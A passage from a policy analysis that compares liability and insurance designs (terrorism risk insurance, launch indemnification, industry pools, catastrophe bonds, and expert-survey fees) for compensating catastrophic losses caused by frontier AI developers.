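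Most other research finds less harm to patients. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps on non-economic damages generally reduce claims and the use of some services without making patients' outcomes worse. A hospital association paid for the review, but its findings match those of many independent studies. One of these found that doctors in military hospitals spent about 5 percent less on hospital care for active-duty patients, who cannot sue, with no measurable harm. Another study in the review, however, found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. Rubin and Shepherd, by contrast, associated caps with fewer accidental deaths outside road traffic, perhaps because lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. Courtemanche and Garuccio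 add that this literature leaves out what victims lose, so it cannot show that caps benefit society overall.

Many of the null results may arise because doctors rarely pay damages themselves and courts judge them largely by what other doctors do. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that when states began holding doctors to national instead of local standards, care improved in areas where it had been poor. This suggests that what courts or statutes require of AI developers could matter as much as the size of the damages.

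The evidence from hospitals applies only partly to rare disasters. A hospital faces claims every year, so its managers can see which mistakes are expensive. A frontier developer may never face a claim for a catastrophe, so a change in its liability can affect its behavior only through its managers' ability to imagine one or through the price of its insurance. On the other hand, a cap on catastrophic damages could remove most of a solvent developer's liability, while the malpractice caps removed only part. The hospital results therefore make it plausible that a cap would make developers less careful, but they can't show by how much.

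No one could repeat the study for AI, because catastrophes would be too rare for anyone to tell from developers' records whether a cap had doubled the risk.

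## Terrorism insurance and space launches: the state as the top layer

Large terrorist attacks and rocket crashes in towns, unlike malpractice claims, are too rare for insurers to learn from. For both, the US government has promised to pay part of the loss after private insurance has paid a first layer.

### Why reinsurers withdrew after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, commercial insurance in the United States generally covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, bore about two thirds of that, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

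Reinsurers could withdraw quickly because most of their contracts lasted one year. Without reinsurance, ordinary insurers would have to cover the next loss alone, so they too began to exclude terrorism wherever state law allowed.

Besides the size of the loss, another reason was that a single morning had produced claims under property, aviation, liability, life and workers' compensation policies, which insurers had treated as largely separate risks. Baird Webel, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, described other difficulties to a House subcommittee. In *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, Webel (2025) explains that insurers have few attacks to learn from and that the government keeps much of the information about threats secret. Terrorists also change their plans and can choose the least protected target, whereas a hurricane's path does not depend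 on which buildings have weak roofs.

Lenders often want insurance in place before they finance a building, and Congress feared that construction would stall. In 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which set up a three-year programme. Insurers must offer commercial customers terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, though the Act does not set the price. Customers can decline the cover, except in workers' compensation. In return, the government shares large terrorism losses with insurers.

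The programme reimburses the victims' insurers and does not cover the liability of whoever caused the harm. A business that bought no terrorism cover gets nothing from it, and the programme excludes home, health and life insurance.

### From certification to recoupment

Federal money flows only after several steps, with these amounts in 2026:

- The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, must certify the event as an act of terrorism. The attack must have caused at least $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses.
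- Insured losses from certified attacks in that calendar year must pass the programme trigger of $200 million.
- Each insurer pays its own losses up to a deductible, which is 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before in the lines of insurance the Act covers.
- Above the deductible, the government pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent.
- Payments stop when insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, counting what insurers and the government have paid together. An insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing above that ceiling.

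The Treasury then gets some or all of its money back through recoupment, a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. Let R be the industry's retention amount, which is $58.7 billion for 2026 or the total insured loss if that is smaller. Let U be what insurers paid without reimbursement. The Treasury must collect

1.4 × (R − U)

and collects nothing compulsory if U is larger than R. It may choose to recoup the rest of its spending too, through a surcharge of no more than 3 percent.

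Suppose an attack hits the customers of ten insurers equally. Each insurer earned $10 billion in covered premiums the year before and has a $2 billion deductible. The table shows how the layers would split insured losses of four sizes, in billions of dollars.

| | Loss of 10 | Loss of 50 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers' deductibles | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Insurers' 20 percent share | 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
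| Federal payment | 0 | 24 | 64 | 64 |
| Insured losses nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Compulsory surcharges afterwards | 0 | 33.6 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

In the $50 billion case, the government in effect makes a loan. It pays $24 billion, then collects $33.6 billion through a surcharge on policyholders. That sum is about 5 percent of two years' covered premiums at the 2025 level. The government bears a net cost only in the larger cases, about $32 billion unless the Treasury decides to recoup more. The surcharge falls on every commercial policy in the covered lines, whether or not the policyholder bought terrorism cover or did anything to protect its building.

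The trigger matters mainly to smaller insurers. An insurer with $100 million in premiums has a deductible of $20 million. If it loses $80 million in an attack that costs the whole industry $150 million, it gets no federal money and bears the full loss, which is four times its deductible. Webel notes that the trigger is irrelevant to roughly the 60 largest insurers because their deductibles exceed $200 million.

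Because an insurer's deductible depends on its premiums, some insurers reach the federal layer after much smaller losses than others. The U.S. Department of the Treasury asked insurers to project their losses from a hypothetical attack in Newark, New Jersey. Of about $1.5 billion in insured losses, the government would have paid $281 million, nearly all of it to captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive collects little in premiums, so its deductible is small even when it covers a very large building. The big commercial insurers would have received nothing. In a second scenario, a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, the government would have paid $4.8 billion of a $14.6 billion loss.

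Congress has moved much of the risk to the private sector since 2002, when insurers had a deductible of 7 percent and the government paid 90 percent of losses above it. The deductible also rises automatically with premiums. But Congress has never adjusted the $5 million and $100 billion figures, which would be nearly $9 million and $180 billion if they had kept pace with consumer prices. Inflation therefore lowers the real value of the maximum policyholders can recover after a very large attack, as it did with the malpractice and vaccine limits.

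### The Boston Marathon bombing

The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the programme has never paid a claim. The closest test came in April 2013, when two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called the bombing an act of terrorism, but the Treasury did not certify it. Insured losses in the lines of insurance that the programme covers appear to have stayed below $5 million, because much of the cost was medical care, which health insurers paid.

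Certification depends on commercial insurance losses as well as the attackers' motives, so an attack can kill or maim many people without qualifying. Many policies exclude only "certified" acts of terrorism, so a shop near the finish line that had declined terrorism cover could be better off if the Treasury did not certify the bombing. The Act set no deadline for the decision, which left insurers and customers unsure which policy terms applied.

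A House bill to renew the programme would address part of this by requiring the Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review, and would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million (IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* (2026)). APPA (2026), a trade group for public power companies, reports that the Treasury asked for and got more flexibility in the timetable.

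### The renewal debate

The programme expires on 31 December 2027. In June 2026 the House passed, by 373 votes to 15, a bill that would extend it to the end of 2034, with the $10 million threshold starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own bill without opposition on 28 September. The two versions differ (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026), so the chambers must still agree on one. The House scheduled a terrorism insurance bill for 8 December (Newsroom America, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*, 2026).

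Insurers want an early decision because a one-year policy sold in mid-2027 would run past the expiry date. Congress has missed a deadline before. In 2014 a House committee wanted to raise the trigger from $100 million to $500 million for most attacks, while the Senate voted to keep it at $100 million, as the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2014) describes. The programme then lapsed for 12 days.

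Insurers had already filed conditional exclusions with state regulators, which would apply if the programme ended. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026), from Senator Crapo's office, claims that these made terrorism cover "effectively unavailable" nationwide. Webel confirms that the lapse activated conditional exclusions, but says it is unclear how widely insurers would apply them if the programme ended for good.

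### Subsidy, prevention and the supply of cover

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for its layer. Between 2003 and 2025, insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums, and captive insurers earned another $13 billion, without paying any significant claims. The subsidy was less generous than it looks, because insurers had to hold the first layer of a risk that many would have preferred to exclude, and one attack on the scale of 2001 could have cost them most of what they had earned.

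In a 2004 study of share prices, the economists Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins, Christopher Lewis and Ran Wei found that the Act was at best neutral for property and casualty insurers, because it took away their option not to offer terrorism cover. Shares in construction, banking and several other industries that the Act was supposed to help mostly fell on news of its progress. The economists suggested that investors might have expected more generous federal aid after an attack if Congress had passed nothing.

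Property owners probably receive much of any subsidy through lower prices. Insurers provide about 31 percent of terrorism cover at no extra charge. When they charge separately for it, it costs about 2.6 percent of the policy's total premium. Some of these prices are low because the risk is low, as it is for a warehouse in Nebraska.

The Congressional Budget Office has argued that cheap federal cover gives owners less reason to protect their buildings or to build somewhere safer. Nobody has measured this moral hazard, and it may be small. Barriers may divert an attacker to the building next door, which reduces the owner's risk much more than society's, and police and intelligence agencies can do more to prevent an attack than a landlord can. A company that creates a danger itself has far more control over it than a landlord has over terrorism, so a free public layer would probably weaken prevention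 more in that case.

The expectation of a government rescue, which Trout calls "charity hazard", could make owners less careful even without the programme. Recoupment reduces this effect slightly, because businesses know in advance that they will repay some of the help.

The case for the programme is that it keeps cover available. In 2025, 75 percent of eligible policies outside workers' compensation included some terrorism cover, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury concludes that private insurers still could not absorb the risk alone. Much of its evidence comes from insurers, brokers and property owners who benefit from the programme. The exclusions that insurers prepared in 2014 are stronger evidence, because they show what insurers planned to do and not just what they told Congress.

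Still, insurers' combined surplus, the assets left after subtracting what they owe, was $1.08 trillion at the end of 2024, about twice its inflation-adjusted level at the start of 2002. That surplus also backs every other property and casualty policy in the country, so insurers could not devote it all to terrorism, but its growth suggests that they could bear a larger first layer.

The most serious gap is that private policies can exclude the worst disasters, and the federal layer above them then does little to help. Webel explains that most commercial policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage, whatever its cause. Workers' compensation is the main exception. Since the government only reimburses what insurers pay, a business contaminated by a radiological bomb could have terrorism cover and still receive nothing.

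### Insurance for a rocket launch

After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the US government stopped using the shuttle for most commercial satellites. American rocket companies then had to compete with Europe's Ariane, which the French government backed against large liability claims. In 1988 Congress promised similar backing for launches that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses. The US government also had its own interest in doing so, because a 1972 treaty makes it liable to other countries for damage on the ground from objects launched from its territory, even if no one was careless.

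Before each licensed launch, the FAA calculates a "maximum probable loss", and the operator must insure to that amount or show that it can pay. The policy must also protect the government and the operator's customers and contractors, much as a reactor's policy covers its suppliers. The law caps the insurance required for claims by the public at $500 million, or at a lower amount if the world market cannot supply that much at a reasonable price. A separate requirement, capped at $100 million, applies to damage to government property.

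Despite its name, the figure is not the largest loss that could happen. The FAA looks for the amount M at which

P(loss to the public > M) < 1 in 10 million

for a single launch. For government property, it uses 1 in 100,000. To find M, analysts estimate how a rocket might fail at each point of its flight, where the debris would fall, how many people it would hit and what their injuries and damaged property would cost.

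The following figures are invented to show how the rule works.

| Loss to the public | Chance of a loss at least this large |
| --- | --- |
| $10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| $60 million | 1 in 2 million |
| $150 million | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 300 million |

This operator must buy $150 million of insurance. Above that, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion in 2025. If the rocket caused a $1 billion loss, the insurer would pay $150 million and the government could pay $850 million. If it caused a $6 billion loss, the operator would owe the roughly $1.85 billion above the federal layer. The regime therefore does not cap the operator's liability, though few launch companies could pay a bill of that size.

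Before the federal layer pays out, the President must send Congress a compensation plan and Congress must vote the money. The government will not pay for an operator's wilful misconduct. No launch accident has led to a federal payment.

Congress has always set an end date for the promise and has extended that date many times. The 2015 extension covered licences whose complete applications arrived by 30 September 2025, so later applications qualify only if Congress extends the date again.

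### Criticisms of the maximum probable loss

The amount of insurance the FAA requires depends on its loss model. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the FAA for valuing each casualty at $3 million, a figure it had not updated since 1988. At that value, 40 predicted casualties would add $120 million to the required insurance; adjusted to 2025 prices, they would add about $330 million. The auditors also found that the FAA estimated property damage as a fixed percentage of the casualty cost, without valuing the buildings under the flight path. Insurers' catastrophe models would estimate this damage better, but they would cost the agency more to use.

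An estimate that is too low moves risk to taxpayers. One that is too high makes operators buy insurance they do not need.

The 1 in 10 million threshold is also more precise than the evidence can support. At 200 launches a year, losses should exceed the required insurance less than once in 50,000 years, far too rarely for anyone to correct the model from experience. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is badly wrong and the true chance of such a loss is 1 in 10,000 per launch. That possibility alone makes the overall chance 1 in a million, ten times the threshold. A 1 in 100 chance of a serious modelling error does not seem too high an estimate for a new rocket that has flown only a few times.

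Another problem is that the $500 million limit on required insurance does not rise with inflation, unlike the government's layer. If it did, it would now be nearly $1.4 billion. The FAA required the full $500 million for the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in 2023. Once a launch reaches the limit, extra risk does not increase the insurance required, and the government takes on that risk.

### What the two schemes offer a new technology

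| | Terrorism programme | Launch regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What determines the private layer | Each insurer's premiums | The estimated loss from the particular launch, up to $500 million |
| What the state charges for its promise | Nothing in advance, then surcharges on all commercial policyholders | Nothing before or after |
| What must happen before the state pays | The Treasury certifies the attack and losses pass the thresholds | Congress votes the money |

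The launch regime matches private cover to danger better than the terrorism program does. In 2012 the FAA's figures ranged from about $3 million to $267 million, so an operator that chose a safer rocket or a route over empty ocean could need much less insurance. The terrorism deductible would be the same for two insurers with equal premiums, even if one covered skyscrapers in Manhattan and the other farm buildings.

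That advantage requires a way to estimate losses that outsiders can believe. Engineers know a rocket's mass, fuel and planned path, and census data show who lives below. A per-model limit for AI would need an equally credible method, and nobody can yet say what loss has a 1 in 10 million chance of following a model's release.

Neither scheme charges a risk-based fee for the public layer, although Congress charged reactor owners a small fee for the early federal nuclear indemnity. The launch scheme gives an operator with $150 million of insurance no financial reason to work harder to prevent a $2 billion loss than a $200 million one. Licensing has to make up for this missing incentive, and the FAA will not normally approve a launch if it expects more than one public casualty for every 10,000 such flights. A company whose debris hits a town can also expect to lose customers and months of flying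 time.

Federal payment is more certain under the terrorism programme than under the space-launch programme. The terrorism statute already appropriates the federal share, so Congress need not vote again once the Treasury Secretary has certified an attack. But the Secretary's decision on certification is final, and policyholders and insurers cannot challenge it in court.

If Congress refused to pay after a launch accident, victims could still pursue the operator for damages above its insurance. A rich operator might compensate them in full at its shareholders' expense, but victims of a small operator's accident would depend on Congress.

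## Industry pools and a public backstop for AI

The United States has no industry pool or public backstop for AI catastrophes. Proposals to create them differ on who should pay when a developer can't, and on whether developers should pay for the risk in advance or only after an accident.

### Making competitors pay the excess

If an accident bankrupted a frontier developer today, its competitors would owe nothing and might win its customers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay any damages the responsible one cannot. Friedman modelled the scheme on state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. The scheme would work with any liability rule, but competitors would rarely pay if courts rarely found developers liable.

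Each developer would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as training compute, AI revenue and the number of parameters (values learned in training) in its models. The agency that insures American bank deposits also uses a formula to set what each bank pays.

If developer A has $20 billion and causes a $100 billion loss, developers B to E must pay the other $80 billion. The formula for dividing this amount gives equal weight to each company's share of the four competitors' total compute, parameters and AI revenue.

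| Developer | Compute | Parameters | AI revenue | Share of the excess | Bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% | $32 billion |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | $24 billion |
| D | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% | $16 billion |
| E | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | $8 billion |

Friedman says that safer companies would owe less, but these three measures mostly reflect size. If D bought the $30 million precaution from the earlier examples, none of them would change, so its bill would stay the same. For safer companies to owe less, the formula would have to include evidence of care, such as audit results.

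Even then, the reward would be modest. If each of D's four competitors has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of leaving an $80 billion excess, D would contribute about $64 million a year on average. Cutting its share from 20 percent to 18 percent would save it $6.4 million a year.

### When competitors start to pay

Friedman considers several triggers. The table applies them to a $100 billion loss, using invented amounts for the second and third.

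| Competitors pay once the responsible developer has | A developer with $20 billion pays | A developer with $500 billion pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid everything it can | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Paid a fixed $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Paid 75 percent of what it can | $15 billion | $100 billion |
| Reached a point that an agency chooses | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |

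The first trigger creates the least moral hazard. A developer with $20 billion would have as much at stake as it does now, so its incentives would not weaken, and victims would gain $80 billion. Like a cap, a fixed trigger weakens incentives most at the richest companies. It would let a conglomerate with $500 billion pass $90 billion of its own loss to smaller competitors.

Friedman nevertheless hesitates to require the responsible developer to exhaust its assets before its competitors contribute. The developer might be close to a safety breakthrough, and its failure could put its staff and technology in the hands of a less scrupulous company. But a bankruptcy court can wipe out the shareholders' stakes while keeping the research team at work, which weakens this argument. If a legislature did make competitors contribute earlier, Friedman suggests treating their money as a loan that the developer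 must repay, and denying the developer government grants and legal safe harbours.

### Would competitors watch one another?

Friedman expects developers who split the cost of compensation to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on audits. Any remaining moral hazard could even help, because a developer that thinks its competitors have become reckless has more reason to press them to stop.

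Competitors would probably have a financial interest in doing so. If A halved its risk with the $30 million measure, it would save only $10 million a year, but its four competitors together would save $40 million. They could give A the missing $20 million and still come out ahead. But even B, which has the largest share, would save only $16 million, so none of them would pay the $20 million alone.

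They would also have to know that A lacked the measure and that the measure worked. Nuclear operators could inspect one another's plants partly because most did not compete for the same customers. AI developers do compete for the same customers, and a competitor's inspector might learn how A trains its models.

Agreements between competitors also raise antitrust problems. Courts judge many such agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass this test, but suggests that the statute include an explicit exemption. The exemption would be hard to draft because delaying a dangerous model may be the most useful thing developers could agree to do, but an agreement to delay products can also protect established companies from a faster competitor.

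The scheme would make a careful developer pay for a careless one. E might owe $8 billion for an accident it had warned about. Friedman answers that under ordinary law the public bears this cost, and has even less influence over A than E does. A foreign developer with no American assets could also ignore its bill, leaving domestic companies or victims to make up the difference. And a start-up would take on a share of everyone else's risk as soon as it counted as a frontier developer.

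### When every developer loses value at once

A disaster that bankrupted one AI developer could frighten investors in the others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophic AI failure could cause a sharp fall in share prices and a credit shortage. By the time of the paper, the leading AI-related companies had produced about three quarters of the S&P 500 share index's returns since ChatGPT's launch.

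The next table adds invented figures for what B to E could raise before and after such a fall. The fall also cuts what A can pay from $20 billion to $5 billion, so the excess grows to $95 billion.

| Developer | Could raise before the fall | Could raise after it | Bill after the fall | Pays after the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, a conglomerate | $400 billion | $300 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion |
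| C | $60 billion | $20 billion | $28.5 billion | $20 billion |
| D | $20 billion | $5 billion | $19 billion | $5 billion |
| E | $10 billion | $3 billion | $9.5 billion | $3 billion |

The fall in value reduces what victims receive from the full $100 billion to $71 billion, and C, D and E, which could otherwise have paid, go bankrupt over an accident at another company. If the law made B pay the remaining $29 billion as well, the pool would in practice be one conglomerate.

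A yearly limit on each developer's payments, like the one for nuclear retrospective premiums, would prevent some of these bankruptcies but make victims wait. Collecting the money in advance would work better, provided the fund held government bonds and not shares in technology companies. But five developers each paying $1 billion a year would take ten years to build a $50 billion fund, ignoring interest. Until then, the fund would have to borrow after a disaster, and lenders would ask whether the industry would survive to repay them.

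Catastrophe bonds avoid this problem because investors hand over the money at the start. A trust holds it and pays investors a high return. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes to claims and investors lose some or all of it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that frontier developers sponsor such bonds. The bonds would probably supply only a thin layer of cover, since they are expensive and, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Investors would also know much less about the risk than the developer.

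### The sketch in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

The July 2026 report combines these sources of money. Private insurers would cover the first losses, catastrophe bonds and a mutual owned by the developers would provide more money, and the government would cover the rest. The report also discusses spreading a bankrupt developer's unpaid liability across the industry, as Friedman proposes.

According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the report sketches about $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. These amounts are not cost estimates. The report gives about $500 million and $13 billion as the layers of the nuclear scheme, and a note describes the proportions in its diagram of an AI scheme as illustrative. The report does say that disasters in the low tens of billions would strain private markets without exceeding their capacity. It treats losses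 above roughly $50 billion as almost uninsurable without the state.

Suppose Congress adopted a $500 million retention and a $20 billion pool of five equal members, with free public cover for the rest of a $100 billion loss. The $30 million safety measure would save the responsible developer about $2.3 million a year. With no scheme, a developer with $20 billion would save $10 million a year. How the government charges for its layer therefore matters more for prevention than exactly where the layer starts.

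The report suggests that a government promising cover in advance could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce. The report adds that the nuclear scheme has earned the American government a modest net income. But no nuclear accident has been large enough to need the public layer, so that income is weak evidence of what an AI backstop would cost.

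Many of the 37 co-authors work for organisations with a stake in the outcome. The lead organisation is Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, some in the industry find the report's warnings overstated and point to the company's commercial interest. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) lists an Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, among the company's investors. Other co-authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, which would benefit from a larger market, or for Anthropic and OpenAI, which would benefit from public cover. Some are at universities or research bodies such as RAND. Co-authors other than Trout, the corresponding author, do not necessarily endorse every claim.

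### Is AI insurable?

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. CSIS reports that it failed three, struggled with five and passed one. The failures included the size of the largest possible loss and how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI. Past losses give little guidance on setting premiums, ranging from 812 Canadian dollars over a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

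According to CSIS, insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risk. Since 2025, several insurers have begun selling explicit AI cover without government help.

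CSIS replies that better data and inspection would create that market years sooner. It also argues that a public backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right, because it would never pay out. The first point is reasonable, but the second isn't quite right. Even if no disaster happens, free public cover can weaken developers' incentives to prevent harm, and while the promise lasts, taxpayers carry a risk that a private insurer would charge to cover.

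Both sides may be right about different losses. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 in 100 chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. Their expected losses total $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, actual losses will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million, which an insurer can plan for. If the errors all come from one defect in a model that every business uses, losses will be zero in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The growth of ordinary AI insurance would show that insurers can handle independent errors. The explicit policies CSIS describes have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, so they provide little evidence that insurers can handle a shared defect.

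### Drafting a federal layer and waiting to use it

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop now but delay putting it into effect. First, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set up a database of AI incidents, with confidential voluntary reports for routine failures and mandatory reports for severe ones. State insurance commissioners would identify which AI losses are excluded from current policies. Congress could then decide how much coverage the private market lacks. Public money would cover only losses beyond the industry's own layer, so that insurers and developers would still have money at risk.

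The paper also wants the statute to define its trigger in advance, by specifying:

- which failures of a widely used AI model count
- how large the combined losses must be
- which official certifies the event

To support this advice, CSIS cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that a policy exclusion for acts of war applied. The parties fought over about $1.4 billion until January 2024, when they settled the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

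An AI trigger would need to cover events that differ greatly from a reactor accident. If a faulty model update cost 40,000 businesses $500,000 each, the total would be $20 billion, but no single claim would look like a catastrophe. Officials would have to establish that the claims had a common cause, and the developer might hold most of the evidence. Officials would also need to know whether the scheme paid the developer's liability, as nuclear cover does, or reimbursed the businesses' own insurers, as terrorism cover does. CSIS borrows from both models without fully settling that question.

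Waiting for loss data makes sense for common failures but less so for catastrophes, because thousands of reports about chatbot errors would be little help in estimating the chance of an attack on power grids that causes $100 billion in losses. Congress might not get direct evidence until such a disaster happened. Government scenario exercises, which AI Frontiers recommends, could produce rough loss estimates sooner. Congress could also enact a small public layer with an early expiry date and adjust it as the estimates improved.

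The non-profit Fathom funded the CSIS paper, which Gregory Allen wrote. Fathom also developed the system of licensed private verifiers that the paper recommends, and one of its staff co-authored *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The two papers' agreement is therefore less independent than it appears, though Fathom has a larger stake in the verifiers than in the federal layer.

### Two other ways to arrange the layers

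*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. The design is distinctive because the pool would pay for recurring losses below the level of a catastrophe, while the government would cover rare disasters, where competitors' money and attention would be most valuable. If a developer's peers paid only for its frequent failures, they would have little financial reason to ask whether its next model could escape. Stetler would instead encourage care by requiring developers to meet safety standards to qualify for cover.

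*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) also borrows from the Price-Anderson Act, but its examples include self-driving cars and hospital risk-assessment tools. Accidents with these technologies should be common enough that, after a few years, a government scheme could set premiums from past claims and perhaps hand the coverage over to private insurers. A scheme for frontier AI catastrophes would be unlikely to have enough claims to do the same.

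### Fees set by a survey of experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers for disasters that private insurers can't cover. Every developer training a model above a compute threshold would have to take part and pay a fee before each training run based on its risk. For an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss, the developer would pay $100 million, whether it had $20 billion or $500 billion in assets.

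Unlike Weil's punitive damages, such a fee does not depend on a smaller accident happening first. It would rise with "effective compute", which is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that learned to build the same model with half the operations would therefore not halve its fee.

A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The probability of each would come from a regular survey of experts, including developers, who know things about their models that the agency does not. Because nobody can check answers about rare disasters against events, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004.

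Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. In Prelec's method, an answer earns the score

ln(actual share of respondents who chose it / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Respondents also earn points for predicting accurately.

Suppose the survey question is whether a training run of a certain size has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. Thirty percent answer yes, but respondents predicted that only about 20 percent would. A yes scores about 0.4 and a no about −0.13. Respondents can't know these scores when they answer, but people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. A person who believes the answer is yes will therefore expect yes to be more common than the average prediction. Answering honestly then gives the highest expected score,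 as long as most other people are also honest.

A developer has a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh this incentive, or leaving a developer's answers out when calculating its own fee. The second option would give a developer a reason to exaggerate the risk, since doing so would raise only its competitors' fees. Trout relies on independent experts making up a large majority of respondents. Trout also proposes fining collusion, rewarding whistleblowers and barring participants from polling experts shortly before the survey.

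The method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so if nearly all of them share a mistaken assumption, the survey results will reflect it. Trout cites studies that support the method but says it needs more testing.

The fee also rewards an individual developer's care less than Trout hopes. He criticises the early federal nuclear fees because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power. But his sample survey question is about the danger of a model trained with a given amount of compute, so a developer that bought the $30 million safety measure would pay the same as one that didn't, unless the survey also covered specific precautions. The fee would still discourage very large training runs, and all developers would gain from research that persuaded experts the risk had fallen.

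Trout would use some of the fee income to support that research. Developers would choose projects to fund, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula therefore directs public money to research that helps many developers, which each developer would otherwise leave to the others to fund. When four developers contribute equally, one more dollar from any of them raises the project's total funding by about four dollars. The formula is also open to fraud, since one developer could secretly split its $4 million among four affiliates and collect the same $12 million.

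Money spent on research would not be available to victims, so the state would have to pay most claims from taxes or borrowing. Even if the fees were saved, it would have to do this after an early disaster, because ten annual fees of $100 million would cover only 1 percent of a $100 billion loss. Trout wants the programme to expire or to shift more responsibility to developers over time. He has kept working on pricing, and *Cristian Trout*, a page from the AI safety research programme MATS, describes a project to help the government predict losses and charge premiums based on risk, which he calls the critical challenge for a good backstop.

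### A loss on the scale of a pandemic

Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI model that helped someone release a similar virus could cause a loss 160 times the size of the $100 billion disaster in the earlier examples.

No industry pool could pay that amount. If five developers could each raise $500 billion, which is far more than some of them have, they would cover about 16 percent of it. The entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers, $1.08 trillion, would add less than 7 percent. Catastrophe bonds would add very little.

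The federal government could borrow trillions, as it did in 2020 and 2021, but the taxpayers who repaid the debt would largely be the people the disaster had harmed. Public money could shift losses from the worst-hit families to everyone else without compensating the country as a whole. A statute could therefore set limited payments in advance for the most serious losses. For example, a flat payment of $500,000 for each of one million deaths would cost $500 billion.

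Charging developers for the expected cost of a catastrophe is more feasible than collecting enough to cover the full loss. If the industry created a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a $16 trillion pandemic, the expected cost would be $1.6 billion a year, or $320 million for each of five developers. The same approach could in principle apply to human extinction, where no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. But the fee would depend entirely on a probability that experts could never check and on the value the government put on everyone's lives.

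## One hypothetical catastrophe under each design

This section compares the designs by applying each to the same hypothetical accident. A developer's model causes a loss of $100 billion, an event that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The developer has $30 billion available to pay claimants, $60 billion in yearly revenue and no insurance. It spent $2 billion on computing to train the model. It has five competitors of the same size, each also with $30 billion available to pay claimants.

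Natural disasters have cost this much, and Friedman cites an estimate of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina. The lack of insurance is also realistic, since Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude critical infrastructure failures, warlike acts and nuclear harm.

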